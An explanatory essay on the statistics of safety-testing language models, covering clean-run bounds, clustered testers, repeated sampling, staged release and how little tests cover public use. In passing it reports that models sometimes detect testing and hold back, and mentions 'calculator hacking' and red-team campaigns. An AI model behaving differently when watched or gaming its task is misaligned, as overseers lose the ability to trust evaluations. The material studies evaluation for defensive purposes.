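With a uniform prior on the failure rate, after *n* clean interactions there is a 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺¹ chance that the rate is below *x*, and a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next interaction fails. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next interaction fails is about half as large, 1/(2*n* + 2).

| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before any test, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.06% |
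| The same chance after 10,000 clean interactions | 1% | 11% |
| Rate that the model is 95% likely to be below after 10,000 clean interactions | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 5,200 |
| Chance that the next 10,000 interactions are clean too | 50% | 71% |
| Clean interactions needed to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 1.9 million |

The two priors give fairly similar answers for failure rates that the test could detect. For much rarer failures, their answers differ by a factor of eleven. 10,000 clean interactions give almost no information about failures that rare, so the answer depends mostly on the prior. Neither prior describes what a developer believes. Before any testing, the uniform prior gives a 99% probability that the model fails more often than once in 100 interactions.

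A developer could try to justify a better prior with a track record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a development method whose products had all been good so far. Starting from a uniform prior, after *n* successes in *n* tries, the chance that the next product is also good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good products, this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh is bad. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The same doubt applies to language models. For example, "calculator hacking" appeared in a new version of a series whose earlier members OpenAI knew well.

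### Very low rates

Engineers reached the limits of testing decades before language models existed. Critical systems on civil airliners were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure even if it met this requirement.

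For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the software, the chance that a program which has run *t* hours without failing will run another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more. An even chance of a billion more clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Prior belief can make up for a short test only if it is already strong. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what observers must believe beforehand for a clean 1,000-hour test to leave them believing there is a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure. In their most favourable example, the observer already had to put that chance at 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

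Butler and Finelli (1993) reached similar numbers at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, a tester would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but the systems Butler and Finelli had in mind were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

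The same result holds for self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. But self-driving cars will sometimes kill people too, and estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on those.

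*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car companies used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact binomial formula. They did use the approximation for the 8.8 billion miles, but they would expect 96 deaths over that distance, and they apply it only above 30.

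Language models avoid part of this problem because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and failures during testing don't kill anyone. Butler and Finelli allowed for such an exception. If a system receives one input a day in use but testers can feed it ten a second, their million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. They also warned that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Checking is the harder part for language models, since another model usually does it and makes its own mistakes. With good automated checking, a developer can probably demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1 million interactions, and perhaps 1 in 10 million. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 1 billion still takes 3 billion clean interactions.

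Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns, because testing finds the common faults early and leaves the rare ones. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose by a factor of 12 between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose by a factor of only 3.7. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly the clean run has to start again after each repair. Retraining a language model carries a similar risk, since it can change replies unrelated to the failure that prompted it.

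Aviation regulators' software standard set out good development practice but left out failure probabilities, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures. British nuclear regulators told plant designers never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate backup systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a later industrial standard, IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing in one part but states in another that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

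Current research on self-driving cars tries to draw stronger conclusions from modest beliefs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors commit only to the few beliefs they can defend, such as a 50% chance that the software doesn't have a certain fault at all, and assume the worst about everything else. With that belief, after 10,000 clean interactions the chance that the next one fails is at most about 1 in 36,000. The uniform prior gave 1 in 10,000, so the belief lowers the chance by a factor of about 3.6, but the rarest failures would require a factor of thousands. The same paper describes staged release, in which a developer starts with little exposure and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. This moves part of the test into public use,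 where a failure may harm people.

### Searching instead of sampling

All these numbers are calculated for testers who send inputs and wait for a failure to happen by chance. A skilled attacker instead tries one approach, looks at the answer and adjusts. Kaur responds to the pessimism by arguing that such a search can be worth thousands of ordinary prompts.

Suppose a search procedure finds the fault in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm in 10% of those that don't. A new model has a 10% chance of passing if it is bad and a 90% chance if it is good, so a pass cuts the odds that it is bad to a ninth of what they were. If we instead use a fixed list of prompts, and a bad model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a good one on 1 in 2,000, the same shift takes about 4,400 prompts without a failure. Three such clean tests cut the odds to 1/729 of their starting value, well below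 the hundredth that Kaur's regulator asked for.

How much a clean test should change our minds depends on how often the procedure flags good models as well as how often it catches bad ones. If it reports the fault in 90% of bad models and 85% of good ones, a clean result only cuts the odds that the model is bad to two thirds of what they were. Five independent clean results would then lower the odds less than one from a procedure that also catches 90% of bad models but rarely flags good ones. Developers often publish an attack's success rate without its success rate against a model they consider safe, which makes the published figure nearly useless for interpreting a clean test.

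The unit we count also matters. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each depending on the last answer, has run one campaign. To repeat it, another operator who hasn't seen the first attempt must start from the beginning.

The 90% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured either rate for a published procedure. Measuring them takes models known to have the fault and models known not to, and there will never be many of either. Suppose a developer has ten of each, and the procedure finds the fault in nine of the bad models and raises one false alarm among the good ones. The 95% interval then runs from about 55% to nearly 100% for the detection rate, and from nearly 0% to about 45% for the false alarm rate. At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, a campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the model has the fault by 1.25 instead of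 9, a slightly smaller reduction than 520 clean prompts gave in Kaur's opening example.

The new model may also behave differently from the ones used for calibration. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and hold back. If the known-bad models didn't do this, the 90% figure is too high for a model that does. Kaur considers this the most serious form of the problem.

A search also requires knowing which fault to look for. A developer can train a model to give out weapon instructions, check that the red team catches it, and then trust the red team somewhat more when it finds nothing in the real model. This check is impossible for a fault that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to send varied inputs, read the replies and count them.

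## How large is the gap between tester sessions and public use?

ChatGPT users sent about 35,000 messages a second in the summer of 2025. At that rate, a test of 10,000 interactions equals less than a third of a second of public use.

### How much the public uses these models

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's own records to count messages sent on consumer plans. In late June 2025, people sent 2.63 billion messages a day on these plans, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. By July, about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. In August, OpenAI announced a total of more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). This figure is probably higher partly because Chatterji and colleagues left out business and school accounts.

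ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026, after adding 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). If each sends as many messages as the average user did in the summer of 2025, the total is now between 4.4 and 5.1 billion a day. The average may have risen or fallen since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started, but the 200 million newest users joined less than six months ago.

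OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT with Google also suggests that 3 billion is now too low. The company claims that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five Google searches. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?*, so ChatGPT would handle about 2.7 billion search-like queries a day, almost as many as all its messages in August 2025. But OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison. If a model runs several searches to answer one message and OpenAI counts each of them, the number of messages behind the claim is much smaller.

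Other companies mostly publish numbers of users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in 2026. Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that these monthly figures aren't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four.

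Google also reports that its models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for other companies' software, or about 46 trillion a day. The number of interactions this represents depends on their average length. It would be about 9 billion a day at 5,000 tokens each, but less than 1 billion at 50,000 each, which is plausible for agents that reread long files at every step.

### How much developers test

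If 100 human testers each sent a message every two minutes for a 40-hour week, they would produce 120,000 interactions. That pace would leave them little time to read the replies, and they would still need 25,000 weeks, or about 480 years, to send as many messages as ChatGPT receives in a day.

Automated tests can be larger. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarizes a study by Williams and colleagues, reports that the study used about 1.3 million past conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These were spread over several versions of GPT-5, so each version got fewer. For coding agents, the researchers used 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees.

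| Test | Interactions | Time in which ChatGPT's users send as many, at 3 billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.015 seconds |
| Largest of the eight suites that Kaur audited | 2,100 | 0.06 seconds |
| 100 testers for a week, at the pace assumed above | 120,000 | 3.5 seconds |
| OpenAI's replay study, all models together | 1.3 million | 37 seconds |

OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurred once in 200,000 messages would happen 15,000 times a day in public use.

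### Failures that testing misses and the public meets daily

The table below applies the detection formula to three test sizes, assuming that the test inputs are independent and resemble the public's. These assumptions favour the tester.

| Failure rate (per interaction) | Chance of a sighting in 1,000 interactions | In 10,000 | In 1 million | Expected public cases a day, at 3 billion interactions | Tests that will probably miss it |
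|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 3 million | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.99% | 30,000 | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | 3,000 | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 300 | all three |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 30 | all three |
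| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 3 | all three |

For a test of 10,000 interactions, the gap runs from a failure rate of about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 1 billion. Below the first rate, testers have less than a 50% chance of seeing the failure. At the second, the public still has a 95% chance of encountering it on any given day. The most common failures in the gap are about 70,000 times as frequent as the rarest, and a test of 1 million interactions reduces that ratio to about 700. If ChatGPT now receives 5 billion messages a day, every figure in the public column rises by two thirds, which is small compared with the tenfold steps between rows.

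Any one user is very unlikely to encounter a failure in this gap. At a rate of 1 in 10 million interactions, ChatGPT would have produced about 2,100 failures a week in the summer of 2025, spread over 700 million users. If the failures fell at random, a given user had about a 1 in 330,000 chance of encountering one that week.

### Releasing to 1% first

A developer can close part of the gap with a staged release. At 3 billion interactions a day, 1% of traffic is 30 million a day. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs once in 10 million interactions has a 95% chance of occurring at least once on the first day. A full release would produce 30 million interactions in about 14 minutes, but it would produce 100 times as many by the end of the day.

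| Share of traffic, for one day | Interactions | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of occurring | Expected cases of a 1-in-1-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 |
| 1% | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 |
| 10% | 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 |
| 100% | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 3,000 |

If the developer catches the one-in-a-million failure after the first day of release to 0.1% of users and withdraws the model, about three people will have encountered it. Releasing to everyone at once would have exposed about 3,000 people in the same time.

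A partial release also lets the developer compare the new model with the old one, which the other users still have. Suppose the old model fails once in a million interactions and the new one twice. In a day at 1% of traffic, the new model produces about 60 failures where the old one would have produced 30, and chance alone would cause a jump that large less than once in 100,000 days. For a failure ten times as rare, the counts would be about 6 and 3. Chance produces 6 or more from an average of 3 about 8% of the time, so a day isn't long enough to tell the models apart.

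One day is also a poor sample because use varies over the week. Chatterji and colleagues averaged their counts over seven days to smooth out this variation, and people presumably ask different things on a Sunday than on a Monday. A full week at 1% gives 210 million interactions, which can reveal failures as rare as 1 in 70 million.

It also matters which users make up the 1%. A developer could give the new model to paying customers first. More than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report that counts personal and business customers together. But paying customers probably use ChatGPT for work more than other users do, and Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of consumer messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with paid work. A developer could also start in the United States, but OpenAI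 says over half of its users write mainly in a language other than English, and this would leave out most of them. Choosing the 1% at random avoids both problems.

### Occurring is not the same as being noticed

These calculations give the chance that a failure occurs, but someone still has to find it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would appear 300 times a day in public use, among 3 billion replies. An automated grader that checks every reply and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would raise 3 million false alarms a day. Even if it also caught all 300 failures, only about 1 flag in 10,000 would be real. At one minute per flag, reading a day's flags would take 50,000 hours, or eight hours of work for 6,250 people.

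The same grader's false alarms are much easier to handle before release. A test of 1 million interactions produces about 1,000 of them, which two people can read in about a day. But the test has less than a 10% chance of containing a real case.

Because the chances of occurrence and recognition multiply, a developer who recognises each case with probability *r* needs, for a 95% chance of recognising at least one,

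*n* = 3 / (*p* × *r*).

By that point, the expected number of cases is *n* × *p*, or 3/*r*. The failure rate cancels out, so the number of people who meet a failure before the developer can expect to know about it depends only on how well the developer recognises it. A rarer failure takes longer to reach that number.

| How the developer looks for a 1-in-10-million failure | Chance of recognising a case | Interactions needed | Time at 3 billion a day | Cases by then |
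|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every case | 100% | 30 million | 14 minutes | 3 |
| Recognises one case in ten | 10% | 300 million | 2.4 hours | 30 |
| Recognises one case in a hundred | 1% | 3 billion | 1 day | 300 |
| Perfect grader, but staff read only 1,000 of its 3 million daily flags | 0.03% | 90 billion | 30 days | 9,000 |

In the bottom row, the grader flags every failure and the reviewers recognize any failure they see, but they review only 1 in 3,000 flags.

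A staged release reduces the number of failures that occur while a flag waits for review. If reviewers take a day to get to a flag, a 1-in-1-million failure occurs 3,000 more times that day at full release and 30 more times at 1%. The formula still gives the same number of cases before the developer notices the failure. With the same chance of recognition, the developer can expect about 3/*r* cases, whether 1% of users have the model or all of them.

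#### Adding a second filter

Suppose a second grader checks everything that the first one flags. Each catches 90% of the real cases that reach it and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good replies. Of the day's 300 real cases, the first grader flags 270, and the second flags 243 of those. The second grader also cuts the false alarms from 3 million to 3,000. About 1 in 13 of the remaining flags is real, and seven people can read them all in a day. Together the graders catch 81% of real cases, so the number of interactions needed rises only from 30 million to 37 million.

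These figures assume that the second grader's mistakes are independent of the first's. Graders built on similar models tend to misjudge the same replies, such as an answer to a novelist's question about poisons. If the second grader agrees with 10% of the first one's false alarms, 300,000 remain, and reading them would take more than 600 people. A second filter therefore helps most when it works differently from the first, for example by checking whether a cited source exists while the first judges the text of the reply.

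Reviewers can easily measure false alarms by reading a sample of the flags and counting how many are wrong. Missed cases are harder to measure because nobody looks at replies the grader has passed, and finding one missed case at 1 in 10 million would mean reading millions of them. A developer can instead plant known failures in the traffic that the grader checks. If the grader catches 45 of 50, the 95% interval for its detection rate *r* runs from 78% to 97%, which puts the interactions needed to find a 1-in-10-million failure between 31 and 38 million. That is precise enough, but it holds only for the kinds of failure the developer planted, and *r* could be close to zero for other kinds.

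### Frequency and severity

If a model has 3 billion interactions a day, a harmless quirk that occurs 3,000 times a day has a rate of 1 in 1 million, and 3 million test interactions will probably show it. A grave failure that occurs once a day has a rate of 1 in 3 billion, and a tester needs 9 billion interactions for a 95% chance of seeing it. If one grave failure does as much harm as a million quirks, the failure does over 300 times as much harm per day as the quirk, but a tester needs 3,000 times as many interactions to find it.

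Developers can work backwards from the number of public cases they would tolerate. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that public use, over *N* interactions, will produce no more than *K* cases on average. The failure rate then has to be below *K*/*N*, and by the rule of three that takes a clean test of

*n* = 3*N* / *K*.

To rule out more than one failure in public use, a test with no failures has to include three times as many interactions as that use. The failures and tolerances in this table are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

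| Failure | Tolerated cases | Highest acceptable rate | Clean interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd turn of phrase | 300,000 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| A reply in the wrong language | 3,000 a day | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Advice to stop taking a vital medicine | 3 a day | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction | 1 a year | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

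The bottom row would require three years of all ChatGPT traffic without a single failure, and any failures would happen to the public. OpenAI therefore recommends its replays for failures common enough to appear in ordinary conversations, and leaves rare, severe ones to adversarial tests and targeted analysis.

Targeted tests can detect much rarer failures because they send only the inputs on which the failure is most likely. Suppose 1 public message in 1 million asks for weapon instructions, and the model gives them in 1 of every 3,000 such requests. The failure then occurs once in 3 billion messages, or once a day if the public sends 3 billion messages a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, testers would need to send 9 billion ordinary messages or 9,000 weapon requests. Jones and colleagues took the targeted approach and had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical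 and biological substances. If public requests for one of those substances were as rare as 1 message in 1 million, ChatGPT's users would take about a month to send 100,000 of them.

The reduction in interactions depends on the testers' requests resembling the ones that determined people send. Someone who wants the instructions can rephrase a refused request many times, and each attempt may be more likely to succeed than anything in the test. A targeted test also measures only how often the model complies, while the number of public cases depends equally on how many people ask. If 1 message in 100,000 were such a request instead of 1 in 1 million, the same model would give out the instructions ten times a day.

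## Why can ten thousand interactions be worth far fewer?

If 10,000 interactions produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. That bound holds only if the interactions are independent, and it applies to public use only if the testers' inputs resemble the public's. Most real tests meet neither condition.

### Two hundred testers, fifty turns each

Suppose 200 testers have 50 interactions each with a model. Each tester has favourite subjects, a way of writing and usually one language, so 50 interactions from one person vary less than 50 from 50 people. Each tester's interactions form a cluster, and the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 when one tester's interactions are no more alike than interactions from different testers, and 1 when either all of a tester's interactions fail or none do. For a rare failure,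 ρ is roughly the chance that an interaction fails, given that another from the same tester did.

Clustering multiplies the variance of a measured failure rate by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of turns per tester. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent interactions that would carry as much information. With 50 turns each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 10,000 turns are then worth about 1,700 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.18% instead of 0.03%.

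The value of 0.1 is a plausible guess. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, ρ is typically between 0.01 and 0.10 in studies of medical teaching, where the clusters are hospitals or courses. Language model tests can cluster more strongly. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores with and without allowing for clusters. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was just 1.10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60%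 too small. Whatever the cause, results with standard errors that far off are worth between a third and a sixth of the interactions behind them.

The 0.18% figure is also only approximate. The design effect compares variances, but the chance of a clean test depends on how failure rates are spread across all the testers, so Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula a heuristic. A clean test also can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no failures to show whether they cluster. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier test that did find failures.

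Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead. It gives every tester a separate failure rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set the average rate, α/(α + β), and the correlation, 1/(α + β + 1). The chance that one tester gets through *m* turns without a failure is the product of

(β + *j*) / (α + β + *j*)

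for every *j* from 0 to *m* − 1. With ρ = 0.1, α + β is 9. If we then find the α at which all 200 testers have a 5% chance of staying clean, the upper bound on the failure rate comes out at 0.086%. In this model, each clean turn makes it likelier that the tester rarely triggers the failure, so the next clean turn is less informative. The first turn counts in full, the tenth counts half and the fiftieth about 15%, which makes a tester's 50 turns worth about 17 independent ones.

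The bound depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on ρ. If a small group of testers triggers the failure in about 1 turn in 10 and everyone else never does, ρ is still about 0.1, but the bound is 0.15%. In all three calculations, 10,000 clustered turns give a bound several times higher than 10,000 independent turns would.

The table shows the bounds for different ways of dividing 10,000 clean turns, all with ρ = 0.1. The last column gives the chance that at least one tester has a habit shared by 1 in 1,000 users.

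| Testers × turns each | Effective sample size | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial | Chance of including the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 5,300 | 0.06% | 0.04% | 63% |
| 200 × 50 | 1,700 | 0.18% | 0.09% | 18% |
| 20 × 500 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 2% |

Suppose a failure happens only to people who mix two languages in one message, and 1 user in 1,000 does this. The chance that none of 200 testers does it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. More messages from the same testers wouldn't help, because those without the habit would never trigger the failure. The developer would need about 3,000 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one person with the habit. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.2 million would have it.

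Turns can also depend on each other within a conversation. A model that has invented a source may keep defending it for several replies. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) models this kind of dependence with λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. At λ = 1, a clean run of any length is as likely as a single clean test, so 10,000 clean results count as one. At λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and 10,000 clean turns count as about 1,000.

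#### A red-team campaign is one trial

Messages from red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its faults, are even less independent, because a hundred of them may build on each other and all pursue one idea that was never going to work. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial.

Suppose 20 red-teamers send 100 messages each and none succeeds. Counting each message as a trial gives 2,000 trials and an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per message. Counting each red-teamer's campaign as a trial gives only 20, so a new campaign by a similar attacker could still have up to a 14% chance of success. A developer needs the 14% figure, because real attackers also adapt. If the red-teamers shared tips, even 20 overstates the number of independent trials. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this kind of calculation in their own favour by counting messages as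 trials.

### Asking again or asking something new

The same arithmetic applies when a tester sends one input several times, with the input as the cluster. With *n* inputs and *k* answers each, the variance formula from Zhang and colleagues simplifies to

(*B* + *W* / *k*) / *n*.

*B* is the between-input part of the variance and *W* is the within-input part. Repetition shrinks only the contribution from *W*. The correlation ρ equals *B* / (*B* + *W*), so even unlimited repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ρ.

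Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these parts for programming. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that marks code automatically, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. On average, about 80% of the problems were solved in all five runs or in none. In the 14 models with comparable settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 under the more detailed instructions. Running each problem an unlimited number of times would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

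Treating all 495 runs per model as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on the 99 problems tested, because repeated runs make that estimate more precise. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to one benchmark at one temperature. The models failed on between 13% and 69% of runs, so the values of ρ may not carry over to failures that happen once in a million interactions.

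Repeating an input helps more when its outcome is less certain. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer to a question is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Six answers to each question cut the variance to 44% of what it is with one answer, and unlimited answers cut it to 33%. Asking six times as many questions once each would cut it to 17%.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the within-input part, because this changes the model's behaviour and can move the variance into the part that repetition can't reduce. With true-or-false questions in the same example, the model would always get right the questions it usually gets right and always fail the others, which triples the between-input variance.

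New inputs cost more than new answers because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating problems becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer, and that five runs per problem is best when it costs about 73 to 88 times as much. Running each input a few times is also the only way to measure *W*.

Reusing inputs helps when comparing models, because the same inputs tend to be hard for different models, so the differences between inputs partly cancel out. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), four models each answered the same 200 prompts eight times. The researchers kept all the answers to a prompt together when calculating uncertainty, which preserves this advantage.

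Published results often mix up prompts and responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't say how many were bad. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five bad responses, so the rate per response was anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them.

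#### What repeated sampling found

Broadwater argues for repeating prompts. His method, accelerated prompt stress testing, is based on how engineers run electronic parts under heat or vibration to make hidden faults appear sooner. He gave 90 prompts covering 18 risk categories, such as fraud and weapons, to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N. He first collected three answers per prompt at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark. He then collected 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and a second model labelled the answers.

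With three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates under the broadest definition were 19.5% and 7.8%, and every model had fewer failure-free prompts than with three. Broadwater concludes that testing only a few answers per prompt can hide large differences between models.

More repeats would expose more prompts that sometimes fail. A prompt with a 2% chance of a bad answer has a 94% chance of producing none in three tries, but only a 13% chance in 100. But extra repeats don't systematically change the average score, and the labels from the long test imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma, well below the 0.978 from the short one. Something other than the number of answers must explain most of that gap, perhaps a difference in grading or in how the scores were calculated. The contrast between near-perfect scores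 and a 19.5% failure rate is therefore weaker evidence for the value of repetition than it looks.

Broadwater's preliminary study with Gemma suggests that the choice of prompts affects the failure rate more than temperature does. On a separate set of prompts, Gemma failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0, the highest he tried. On the main set, the same model failed 19.5% of the time at temperature 0.

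In his cost example, fifty answers to each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model, against $0.06 for three answers to each. If a failure needs a kind of input that makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, 225 prompts have only a 20% chance of including it, however often the model answers them. The same 11,250 answers spread over 11,250 different prompts would almost certainly include it. Writing more prompts would cost extra, but 3,000 would be enough for a 95% chance of including it.

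### A clean test covers only the use it sampled

New inputs help only if they represent what the model will receive in public use. In Kaur's example, all of a model's failures occur on one kind of input, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of public use. However large the test is, it can miss every failure while the public failure rate is close to 100%. A test with no failures on one input distribution therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate under another, unless the developer makes an assumption about how the two are related.

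One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than 20 times as common in public use as in the test. The public failure rate can then be at most 20 times the test's. After 10,000 independent clean interactions, that puts the public rate below 0.6%, compared with 0.03% for the test. If some kinds of public input never occur in the test, the factor is infinite and this reasoning gives no bound. Suppose the test matches 98% of public use perfectly and omits the other 2%. The model could fail every time on the omitted part, so the public failure rate could still be just above 2%, and a billion more interactions of the same kind could not rule out a rate of 2%.

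Kaur compared two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Kaur scored the similarity of pairs of texts by the words they share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Pairs of prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 on the two measures, while pairs made up of a benchmark prompt and a real message scored about 0.06 on both. By two further measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real messages, so agreement between them is not evidence that either represents ordinary use.

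The threefold gap in similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Harmful requests will naturally resemble each other more than they resemble questions about recipes and homework. Kaur also points out that the real messages come from ordinary use, whereas deliberate attackers tend to cause the most serious failures. The benchmarks could differ from ordinary messages but resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Testing that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. The sample also contains only opening messages, so it can't show how benchmarks compare with later turns of a conversation.

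### Failures that short tests leave out

Long conversations are the clearest case of a condition that testers tend to omit. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

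If such a failure starts only after 100 turns, 200 testers who each stop after 50 turns cannot see it. The developer could instead use the 10,000 turns for 200-turn conversations, but that allows only 50 of them. If all 50 were clean, the model could still fail in up to 6% of long conversations. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean conversations, or 600,000 turns.

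OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The model could still fail in almost 1 in 20 of them. In May 2026, the company announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) to help the model detect risk that emerges gradually.

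Some failures may appear only after more than one conversation. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that ChatGPT can refer back to a user's earlier chats, which makes consistent safeguards harder to maintain. Testers with new accounts have no earlier chats, so even thousands of them would miss a failure that depends on months of history.

New tools create the same blind spot. The calculator hacking described earlier involved a web browser, so testers who ran the model without one could not have seen it, no matter how many questions they asked. Broadwater's method uses single prompts and doesn't cover tools or memory, and he leaves agents to future work.

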